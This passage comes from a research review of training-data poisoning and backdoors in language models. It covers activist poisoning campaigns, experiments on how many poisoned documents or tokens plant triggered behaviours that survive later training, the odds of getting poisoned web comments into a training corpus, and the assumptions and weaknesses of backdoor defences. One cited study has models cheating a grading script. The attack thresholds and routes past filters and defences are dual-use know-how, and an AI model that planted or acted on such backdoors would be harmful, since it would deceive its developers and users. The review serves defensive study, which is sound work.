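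Xu and colleagues leave out backdoors because their difficulty depends largely on the trigger, but Sun and colleagues found a similar spread in success rates between goals. Qwen-3-8B, the model with the 91.5% success rate, averaged only 46.5% over all 16 versions of the poem attack. The most successful version inserted years from a category, five times per response. For people's names, insisting on one fixed name worked far better than accepting any name from a list. Success also fell with output length, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000, evidently over a different mix of runs from the one behind the 38.8% average. An attacker who wants a particular person's name in thousand-word stories wouldn't achieve that goal by switching to an easier attack, such as inserting years in short poems.

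### Untargeted attempts on language models

The image results don't transfer directly to language models. A classifier gives one label per input, so its error rate is a natural measure of damage, but a language model can get worse at arithmetic while staying just as good at summarizing. Ghitu and Wicker list degraded benchmark performance among the malfunctions that earlier researchers caused by poisoning language models, but their own experiments concern guarantees and don't measure how much poison is needed to cause such damage.

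Some people are nevertheless trying to cause it. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' web crawlers to collect code with deliberate bugs as training data. Its stated aim is to damage AI systems in general. A source told The Register that its members work for major US AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a wider movement that hopes to feed future models enough bad information to make them less useful. One Reddit community devoted to the idea started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

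This is clearly untargeted poisoning, since the activists want models to get worse and don't much mind how. They also need less secrecy than the freelancer. If developers notice the poison and have to spend money filtering it out, the activists might count that as a success.

Their best-known result is a different kind of attack. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search summaries wrongly reported that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes this partly to activists on Reddit, who had been spreading the story about Vance, and partly to the AI combining its sources badly. The goal was targeted by Ghitu and Wicker's definition, because the activists had chosen a specific false claim about a specific person. However, an AI search tool summarises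 web pages it finds when the user asks, so it can repeat a false story that was never in its training data. The incident is therefore not evidence that anybody poisoned a model's training.

It is unknown whether the campaign has affected any model's training. If broad damage required poisoning 3% of the data, as in the image experiments, the activists would need 330 billion tokens for the 11-trillion-token training run that Vassilev and colleagues mention, or about 7 million from each of the 46,000 followers. The true share for language models could be much higher or lower, and activists could concentrate on a narrow subject such as one programming language. Software can easily generate bad text, so the harder part is probably getting crawlers to collect it and developers' filters to let it through. If the campaign did make a model slightly worse, outsiders would struggle to detect it because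 they have no version trained without the bad text to compare it with.

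## How much poison the attacker needs: counts, percentages and later training

The figure of 330 billion tokens for the activists assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus doesn't protect the model and gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned text. Experiments since 2025 support the fixed-number view for simple backdoors, but the number needed varies widely between attacks.

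### From a share to a count

At a poisoning rate of ε, an attacker can place ε*N* tokens of poison in a corpus of *N* tokens. The rate and the count describe the same budget for any one corpus, but a fixed rate allows more poisoned tokens as developers train bigger models on more data. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is 20 training tokens per weight. Under that rule, a budget of 0.1% is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 260 million tokens for one with 13 billion. For the 11-trillion-token training run mentioned earlier, it is 11 billion tokens.

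Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set the attacker's budget as a share of the training data, at 0.1%. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then applied clean SFT and DPO. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this later training. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, on up to 100% of prompts. Another made it repeat its prompt, which might contain private information. The third had no trigger and shifted the model's preference between two products, or towards a false fact. The fourth, a backdoor for getting harmful answers, failed. Zhang and colleagues don't credit safety training for this, because the models couldn't give coherent harmful answers even before it.

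The gibberish attack clearly worked when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Since every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the experiment can't show whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned tokens or a fixed share of the data.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their percentage in the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

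The attack again trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the output rose. Perplexity is roughly one divided by the probability of a typical token, so it is high for random text. They judged the text to be noticeably broken when perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with a rise of more than 200, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

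The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so its poisoning rate was about 0.00016%. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens, and its rate was 0.0035%, about 22 times as high. The attack worked about equally well on both, although the smallest model should have been much easier to poison if the rate determined success.

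The results of the two gibberish studies are also closer in tokens than in percentages. The poisoning rate for Souly and colleagues' largest model is about a sixth of the lowest rate that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues. The threshold is between 168,000 and 420,000 poisoned tokens in Souly and colleagues' study, and between 100,000 and 1 million in Zhang and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations and measured the effect after further training.

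The "near-constant" number in the paper's title could still vary between models. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the threshold could be 110 for one model and 240 for another. Model size and data also grew together in most of the runs, so two effects might have cancelled out: more clean data might weaken the poison, while a larger model might learn more from each poisoned document. The runs with half and double the data test this by varying the data fourfold at a fixed model size, but only for the two smaller models. The corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43. Applying the constant number to 11 trillion tokens means extrapolating by another factor of 42.

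### What else changes the number

To run tests with less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training the open model Pythia-6.9B from snapshots its developers had published. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% by changing the number of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and how often such batches appeared. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. It made little difference whether the snapshot came from a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through or near the end.

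When a larger part of each batch was poisoned, the attack required more poisoned examples in total, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. This should matter little to an attacker on the web, whose 250 documents would rarely land in the same batch.

In fine-tuning, too, the count mattered more than the share. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and summarised the results with a fitted formula:

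success rate ≈ 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^β),

where *n* is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so it is best read as a summary of these runs.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The German backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The learning rate had a much larger effect than dataset size. In the 1,000-example dataset, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The freelancer's 50 pairs are within this range, so the company's training settings could determine whether customers hear about Corvane.

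The order of the data also mattered, and poison worked best when it was spread evenly through fine-tuning. When all the poison came first, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the Llama backdoor's success rate close to zero.

### Whether a pretraining backdoor survives

A backdoor that disappears in later training is of little use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues found that the German backdoor in Pythia almost disappeared after further training on 2,000 German questions with English answers. They did not put their 72 models through SFT, preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

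That test favours the defender, because the new examples directly contradict the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues chose them to imitate safety training, which pairs harmful requests with harmless answers. The test is reasonable for a backdoor that switches off refusals, but less relevant to one on a subject that safety training doesn't cover, such as kettles.

Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoning survives a complete training pipeline. Their attacker, described earlier, knows almost nothing about the victim and can only add pretraining text, and so is much weaker than one who can poison an agent's fine-tuning set. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using about 144,000 SFT examples, 9,369 preference pairs and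 reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. All the data in these later stages was clean.

One trigger was the company name in a file path. The other was a string of rare characters that the attacker must get the agent to read, for instance on a web page. An attempt succeeded if the agent's output contained the attacker's command. The table gives the success rates after all the clean stages, averaged over three training runs.

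| Trigger | Model size | At least one success in 32 attempts | Lowest and highest run | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5%, 30.6% | 0.7% |
| Company name in a path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4%, 83.5% | 10.9% |
| Company name in a path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9%, 96.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare characters | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0%, 3.6% | 0.1% |
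| Rare characters | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3%, 9.4% | 0.4% |
| Rare characters | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8%, 20.0% | 1.8% |

Models that Hu and colleagues trained without poison never produced the command. For the largest model and the path trigger, clean SFT strengthened the backdoor, raising the 32-attempt figure from 30.2% to 92.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had to learn the format of a conversation before it could act on what it had learned in pretraining. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then changed the figure by about one percentage point each.

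The results depended heavily on the kind of text the attacker used. Those in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. With the same budget of 0.1%, documents that imitated conversations with a poisoned agent reached only 3.2% with the path trigger on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way, but not what the model has learned as knowledge. A poisoning budget means little unless the threat model also specifies what the attacker writes. None of these three studies optimised its poison against a surrogate model, as Bouaziz and colleagues did.

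### What 32 attempts do to the figures

Allowing 32 attempts turns 50.9% into 92.7% and 1.8% into 10.5%. Even so, the increase is smaller than the formula for independent attempts predicts. With a 1.8% chance each time, the agent would produce the command at least once on

1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44%

of prompts. The measured figure is 10.5%, so the successes must cluster on certain prompts and in certain training runs. An attacker who can't choose the prompt gains less from repetition than the simple formula suggests.

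Someone who asks the agent to do one job in a folder with the company's name in its path faces roughly the per-attempt risk, which is about one in two with the largest model. The 32-attempt figure is closer to the risk for a company whose staff make such requests all day. With rare characters, most prompts in the test never produced the command.

### Lower rates, in tokens and documents

Hu and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates on their largest model, using the rare-character trigger and one training run per rate. The documents averaged about 200 tokens.

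| Poisoning rate | Tokens of poison | Documents | Success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 1,000 test prompts, the last two rows represent 8 and 14 prompts, so the apparent improvement at the lowest rate is probably noise. The backdoor itself seems real, because the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

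The paper's abstract gives the 92% success rate and the 0.0005% poisoning rate in one sentence, but they belong to different triggers. Hu and colleagues tested the path trigger on the largest model only at a 0.1% poisoning rate and with 250 documents, and it never worked with 250. The 92% success rate therefore used about half a million documents, and these experiments don't show how far an attacker could reduce that number.

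### Do the two studies disagree?

Hu and colleagues got a 0% success rate with 250 documents in all five runs they tried, across three model sizes and both triggers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues' headline result, because the documents were much shorter. Together they held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the 420,000 in the earlier study. The run with 2,500 documents was closer to the earlier study in tokens, and its backdoor barely worked.

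| | Zhang and colleagues | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
| Pretraining data | 100 billion tokens at every size | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens in the main runs |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish | Gibberish | One exact command |
| Poison in the smallest success | 1 million tokens | 420,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens, with 1.4% success |
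| Clean training before the test | SFT and DPO | None | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning |

The remaining gap has at least two plausible causes. An exact command with a particular web address is probably harder to learn than gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured success after three further stages of training, while Souly and colleagues measured it straight after pretraining. A fair comparison would plant the same behaviour in both set-ups and test it at the same stage of training.

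Hu and colleagues' main runs can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters, since all of them poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. A few additional runs varied the corpus size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, the attack success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. These figures show no steady trend, and each comes from one run. In the main experiment, success ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across runs that differed only in their random seed, so the additional results are too noisy to show which one matters.

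The studies also leave open whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with size in all their experiments at 0.1%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite after fine-tuning. It trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, the share of comparisons in which the model preferred the attacker's choice rose by about 19 to 21 points at every size. After clean SFT, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest. Ordinary training may remove a preference without a trigger more easily than a rule triggered by a rare string, but all of these models are small by current standards.

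Graf and colleagues' results before fine-tuning are consistent with the idea that the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens, not their percentage of the training data. At a constant poisoning rate of 0.001%, the shift was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. They used about 40 tokens of training data per weight, so the smallest model saw roughly 26,000 tokens of poison and the largest 520,000. Larger models may also learn more from each example, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

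### When clean data strengthens the poison

Stating a poisoning budget as a count or a percentage assumes that extra clean data either makes no difference or weakens the poison. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports cases where extra clean data strengthens the poison.

Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on poisoned examples, which showed a model cheating to pass a grading script under a prompt that made passing its only goal. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned responses about 7% of the time under that prompt, similar to the rate before fine-tuning. They then mixed in clean examples with a normal assistant prompt until only 20% of the data was poisoned. The rate under the first prompt rose to 16%, and the responses became qualitatively worse. The rate under a normal prompt did not change, so adding clean data had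 produced a backdoor.

They explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, suppose the strength of a trait is

*a* · (task) + *b* · (trigger),

where each bracket is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The poisoned examples always contain both features, so they only require *a* + *b* = 1. Clarke and colleagues propose that training tends to credit the task, which makes *a* large and *b* small. The trigger then has little effect on other tasks. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger force *a* to 0, which leaves *b* = 1, and now the trigger brings out the trait wherever it appears.

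The freelancer benefits from this kind of contrast without arranging it. If the company trained only on the 50 poisoned pairs, the model might learn to recommend Corvane whenever asked about appliances. The other 9,950 pairs, which don't mention a neighbour, train it to tie the recommendation to the phrase. Souly and colleagues created a similar contrast in their fine-tuning data by matching every poisoned harmful request with a refused one that had no trigger. Their finding that more clean data makes little difference may therefore apply only when the data already contains some contrast.

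The same poison can be harmless in one dataset and effective in another, so a threat model that states the attacker's poison budget also needs to describe the clean data around it. For the same reason, a company could fine-tune a test model on the freelancer's pairs alone, find nothing odd, and then create the backdoor by adding its own data.

The evidence so far comes from small models and datasets built for the purpose, and a 20% poisoning rate is far higher than any in the pretraining studies. Clean data can also weaken the poison's effect, as it did in some of Muhamed and colleagues' runs.

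### Can an attacker get the poison in?

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A fair objection is that this skips the hardest part of an attack, getting the poisoned text past crawlers and filters.

An attacker can realistically get some text into a model's training data. Anthropic says that models like Claude train on public text that includes personal websites and blog posts. Earlier work on poisoning web-scale datasets estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before a snapshot. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of one open training corpus, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of that corpus through Wikipedia alone, well above their budget of 0.1%.

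That conclusion depends heavily on the corpus. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer collection. By the same reasoning, an attacker could alter about 0.004% of Dolma 3's documents. The two figures for Wikipedia's share may not be directly comparable, since documents vary in length, but poisoning 0.1% of the corpus no longer looks easy by this route, although poisoning 250 documents still does.

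Graf and colleagues also followed poison through the stages between a web page and a training set, using public comments as the way in. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Of those, 5.5% were on pages that passed the filters for format, language and quality used for Dolma 3. The chance that a randomly chosen page carries the poison into the training data is therefore

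0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus would have to try to post comments on about 190,000 pages. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. About 6,300 of the pages would have one, and automated posting could easily handle that many.

These estimates probably make the attack look easier than it is. For good ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, so they did not measure how many comments moderators and spam filters would remove. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

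The figure of 250 documents also doesn't apply directly to comments, which are much shorter. The poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents in Souly and colleagues' study. Matching the 420,000 tokens in those 250 documents would take about 8,400 surviving comments. It is unclear whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters, because none of these studies varied document length while holding the number of documents fixed.

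Whether poison survives until training also depends on its content. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to shift a model's beliefs. Zhang and colleagues similarly expect that filters might catch gibberish but would let most ordinary English prose through. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence for needing only a small, constant number of poisoned documents, is therefore also one of the easiest to remove. The attacker also needs a way to get the text into the training data. Advertisements were useless for this because their text doesn't appear in the version of a page that Common Crawl stores.

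Contractors don't have to get their data past a crawler, but there is less evidence about them. Zhang and colleagues consider poisoning after pretraining less practical because companies often check that data by hand. The dismissals at OpenAI mentioned earlier show that the company catches some rule-breaking, but not how often a deliberate attacker would succeed.

The possibility is worth taking seriously because one person could write the 50 to 90 examples used in the fine-tuning experiments in a few days. Manual checks are also more practical for fine-tuning data than for pretraining data. If somebody at the appliance company read a random 5% of its 10,000 pairs, the chance of missing all 50 of the freelancer's would be about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%. The reader would probably see two or three of them, but might not find them suspicious, since each shows only a customer asking on behalf of a neighbour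 and getting a recommendation for a kettle.

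## What defence papers usually assume

The appliance company can read a sample of the freelancer's pairs only because it holds the data. Most recent defence papers assume a defender who has received a finished model and never sees its training data. The papers' other assumptions vary more, and they can rule out a method for a particular defender even if it scores well.

### The trainer and the recipient

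A defender who trains on untrusted data, like the company that hired the freelancer, has access to the data and the training procedure, while one who receives a finished model has at most its weights and sometimes can only query the model through a service.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, propose one method for both. It starts from a measurement of what a trigger does inside a model. If *h*_ℓ(*x*) is the list of numbers that layer ℓ computes from a prompt *x*, the effect of a trigger *t* at that layer is the average over many prompts of

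*h*_ℓ(*x* with *t*) − *h*_ℓ(*x*).

For backdoors with the same goal, these averages pointed in similar directions from the middle layers onward. Their cosine similarity was 0.8–1.0 for triggers of the same kind, and 0.6–0.8 when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style or sentence structure. The defender therefore plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. This also weakens the attacker's backdoor. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful requests phrased like Shakespeare got past the model's refusals 93% of the time before the defence and 7% afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left the figure at 88%.

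A trainer mixes the dummy examples into the collected data, while a recipient adds them in an extra round of fine-tuning. Neither looks for the poison, even though the trainer could read the data.

The other methods discussed here are for recipients. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPurify, which is meant for a service that checks suspicious models people submit. The service simulates many attacks in advance, averages the changes they make to the weights, and suppresses whatever resembles that average in a submitted model. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) deals with backdoors that insert a false step into a model's written reasoning, such as multiplying a correct answer by 2.1. The defender fine-tunes the model to point out suspicious phrases and steps and then ignore them. *Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, which screens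 each input to a model that the defender can reach only by sending text. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that reads a model's files and lists likely triggers.

Papers often use three older methods as comparisons. CROW (2025) fine-tunes a model so that its internal state changes smoothly from layer to layer, because triggers tend to cause jumps. BEEAR (2024) looks for the shift that a backdoor causes in the model's internal representation of text and trains the model to resist it. CleanGen (2024) compares the suspect model with a trusted one as the suspect model generates text, without changing the weights. Where the suspect model gives a token a far higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen uses the trusted model's output instead. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested CROW and CleanGen against an attacker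 who builds the model.

| Defence | Attacker's control | What the defender can reach | Clean or trusted material | What the defender knows of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | Training data, or the whole training run | Weights; in one setting also the training data | Prompts with safe answers | The planted behaviour |
| ProtoPurify (Chen and colleagues) | The whole fine-tuning run | Weights | The clean base model and public datasets | Nothing |
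| Critical-CoT (Truong and Le) | Fine-tuning, or the user's prompt | Weights | A clean auxiliary model and reasoning problems | Nothing |
| Scanner (Microsoft) | Training of the weights | Weights | None named | Nothing |
| BEAT (Yi and colleagues) | The whole training run | Text in and out | Harmful test prompts and a model that compares texts | The planted behaviour |
| CROW, as Das and colleagues tested it | The whole fine-tuning run | Weights | A small set of clean prompts | Nothing |
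| CleanGen, as Das and colleagues tested it | The whole fine-tuning run | Output probabilities | The clean base model | Nothing |
| BEEAR, as Iwahana and colleagues tested it | The whole training run | Weights | Safety data | The planted behaviour |

None of the eight defences requires the defender to know the trigger. Six need access to the weights, three need a trusted model that can write text, and three need to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted. Only the dummy backdoor has a version for someone who holds the training data.

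Chen and colleagues make a similar comparison of 14 earlier methods for removing backdoors. Ten need clean data from the task the model will perform. SANDE and BEEAR require the defender to know the planted output, and LMSanitator requires the defender to know whether the model's job is to classify text or to write it. Only CROW has none of these requirements. But the comparison leaves out whether a method needs a clean copy of the base model, which ProtoPurify does and CROW doesn't.

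### Control after release, and access to the weights

Defence papers can reasonably assume that an attacker loses control of a downloaded model once it is released. The attacker can still try to get the trigger into an input. In half of their tests, Truong and Le also let the attacker rewrite the user's prompt and add worked examples containing the false step. The model may be clean in that case, so this is a different kind of attack from training-time poisoning, and good results against one are little evidence of good results against the other.

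Most of these methods rely on the model's weights, because a defender who downloads a model can also read them. The exception is Yi and colleagues, whose attacker uploads a model to a platform such as Hugging Face but lets users reach it only through an API, either to protect intellectual property or to make defence harder. A cautious company could refuse such a model when open alternatives exist. But anyone who builds on a commercial closed model cannot read its weights either, which is one reason Yi and colleagues included GPT-3.5-turbo in their tests.

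BEAT works with a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. The defender samples several replies to the probe alone, then several replies to the probe followed by the user's input. Because refusals usually come at the start of a reply, comparing the first ten words or so is enough. If *M*(*p*) stands for the replies to the probe *p* and *M*(*p* + *x*) for the replies with the input *x* attached, BEAT blocks the input when

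*D*(*M*(*p*), *M*(*p* + *x*)) > ε,

where *D* measures how different the two sets of replies are in meaning and ε is a threshold the defender picks. A trigger that switches off refusals also switches them off for the probe, so the replies change sharply. An ordinary question leaves the refusals in place, and so does a harmful request without the trigger. Across eight attacks, the average chance that a triggered input looked more suspicious than an untriggered one was above 99.6%.

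This is impressive for a defender who sees only text, but checking each input requires several extra replies, and the method detects only triggers that affect refusals. It would miss a model that recommends Corvane when a customer asks on behalf of a neighbour. It is also less safe here than with a downloaded model to assume that the attacker's control ends at release, because whoever runs the service could replace the model after the defender has tested it, or learn to recognise the probes.

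### An unknown trigger and a known behaviour

Defenders are right to assume they won't know the trigger, since an attacker has no reason to reveal it, but this doesn't mean a defence will work for every trigger. Truong and Le train their model on about 50 triggers of three kinds: symbols, odd phrases and natural phrases. They say this training did not include the two triggers in their main tests, an emoticon and the phrase "In arcane parlance", yet they give both as examples of training triggers. In a further test, the defended model identified the trigger "In your opinion" 97.5% of the time, but the training set included the similar "What do you think?". The evidence that the method generalises to new triggers is therefore weaker than the detection rates suggest.

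The paper acknowledges that its method looks for abnormal text and hasn't been tested on triggers defined by a topic or an intention. It also argues that false alarms do little harm, because ignoring a phrase rarely changes the answer to a reasoning problem. That is plausible for arithmetic, but less so for an assistant, where the ignored phrase may contain a detail that affects the answer, such as a user's mention that a neighbour can't lift a heavy kettle.

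Iwahana and colleagues instead assume that the defender knows the planted behaviour, such as answering harmful requests, but not the trigger. This is more than most recipients know. In their tests, planting and removing a dummy backdoor that made the model insult its user did not reliably remove a backdoor that switched off refusals. They suggest planting and removing several dummy backdoors together, though this would take more computation and might make the model worse. In the assumption's favour, a developer can often name a few behaviours that would be disastrous and defend against those. The appliance company would probably think of harmful answers, but might not think of kettle advertising.

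ProtoPurify formally requires no knowledge of the attack, but it does better with some, and in effect it assumes that a future attack will resemble some past one. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues built the average from only ten simulated attacks. After the defence, the real attack still succeeded 24–37% of the time when they chose the simulated attacks at random, but only 5–12% when they simulated attacks with the right kinds of trigger. In the main tests, they left out simulations that used the dataset under test but do not report leaving out those that used the same attack method. However, two attacks that weren't part of the classification tests succeeded only 6–8.5% of the time after the defence, so the method isn't confined to attacks it has already simulated.

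### Clean data and trusted models

The assumption that a defender has clean data is easiest to grant when the defender needs only a little. The appliance company's staff could write a few hundred question-and-answer pairs themselves. Public datasets are cheaper, but somebody may have poisoned those too, and their general examples may not cover the behaviour the attacker chose. Iwahana and colleagues needed 200 examples with safe answers to remove a dummy backdoor in their main tests. Truong and Le found that about 1,000 examples, half of them clean, were enough for Critical-CoT.

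A trusted model is a much bigger assumption, because a defender who has one could use it instead of the suspect one. The usual answer is that the suspect model can do something the trusted one can't. A company might download the stranger's assistant for its knowledge of appliances and get the general-purpose base model from the original developer. Chen and colleagues need the base model because they subtract its weights from the submitted model's to see what fine-tuning changed.

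Both ProtoPurify and CleanGen would struggle if the base model already contained the backdoor, as it would after an attack like the pretraining poisoning by Hu and colleagues. ProtoPurify's subtraction of the base weights would cancel out the backdoor, because both models would share it. CleanGen would detect no suspicious difference in probability, because both models would be likely to write the attacker's text. Using the base model as a reference therefore protects against a malicious fine-tuner but not against anyone who poisoned earlier stages.

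Das and colleagues gave CleanGen the most helpful reference possible, the same clean model that the attacker had started from. Their victim also wanted only good general performance from the download, not a particular skill, so the victim could have deployed the reference model instead. Testing whether CleanGen can remove the backdoor and keep a useful new skill would need a model fine-tuned to have such a skill.

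Recipients also don't know whether their model is poisoned, so a defence should do little harm to clean models. When Chen and colleagues applied ProtoPurify to two clean classifiers, accuracy fell by 1.6 and 2.6 points. That loss may be acceptable for a model from a stranger, but a company that applied the defence to every model it used would lose accuracy mostly on models that were never poisoned.

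### Strong attackers on paper

Many papers describe an attacker with full control of training and then test the defence against ordinary data poisoning. Das and colleagues report that earlier work on backdoors mostly used poisoning rates of 5% or less. Such rates suit an attacker who can only add examples to somebody else's data, not one who runs the training.

| Source | Attacker the paper describes | Poisoning rates tested | Adaptive attacker tried? |
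|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues, finished-model setting | Controls the training data and algorithm | About 1%; 50% in one test | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Controls all of fine-tuning | Not stated | Yes |
| Truong and Le | Poisons fine-tuning or rewrites prompts | Not stated | No |
| Das and colleagues | Builds the model | 5%, 33%, 50% and 100% | No |

In their main tests, Iwahana and colleagues mixed 200 poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones. That is enough to plant a backdoor, as Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results would predict, but the tests don't show how hard the backdoor would be to remove if the attacker had used ten times as many poisoned examples. In a test on insults, half of the data was poisoned, and the dummy method still reduced the attack's success rate to 0–3%. This is evidence that the method doesn't depend on a low poisoning rate, although the planted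 output was always the same short phrase.

An attacker who controls training can also alter the loss, as Kurita and colleagues did, or train several models and release the most robust one. Chen and colleagues come closest to using this freedom, since one of their attacks, BadEdit, changes the weights directly instead of training on a poisoned dataset. ProtoPurify reduced BadEdit's success rate on film-review sentiment from over 93% to less than 10% on both models tested.

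The attacks in Truong and Le's fine-tuning tests would have been poor in practice. Poisoning cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on clean school-level arithmetic problems from 93.9% to 74.4%, which a buyer who ran that benchmark would have noticed. Critical-CoT stopped the false reasoning step in more than 99% of cases, but an attacker with full control would have reason to train a model that stays accurate on clean questions, and its backdoor might be harder to suppress.

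### What heavier poisoning did to two defences

Das and colleagues tried to close part of this gap with more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model. They call their attacker "white-box", meaning that it has full control of training as well as knowledge. The attacker fine-tunes a model to write favourably or unfavourably about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden, then publishes it. Two of the five attacks use trigger words. In the other three, the topic itself is the trigger, so any question about OpenAI, for example, sets off the bias.

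They varied the poisoning rate and tried attaching the biased text to an ordinary answer. An attacker might hope this would tie the bias to useful behaviour, so that removing the bias would damage that behaviour too, but attaching the text had inconsistent effects. Another AI model, GPT-5-nano, scored the negativity of each output from 0 to 1. Without a backdoor, the average score was 0.13.

Virtual Prompt Injection, one of the topic-based attacks, was the most effective at planting a negative bias. The attacker instructs GPT-4 to answer questions about a topic negatively, then trains the model on the questions and answers without the instruction. The table averages Das and colleagues' scores for this attack across the three topics and across training with and without the attached ordinary answer.

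| Poisoning rate | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 33% | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The attack was no stronger at higher poisoning rates, but CROW's effect depended on the rate. CROW lowered the negativity in all six combinations of topic and training method at 5%, but raised it in five of the six at 100%. A paper that tested CROW only at 5% would have reported a modest success against this attack. Das and colleagues suggest that more poison embeds a backdoor more firmly, which could explain why CROW stopped helping but not why it made the outputs more negative.

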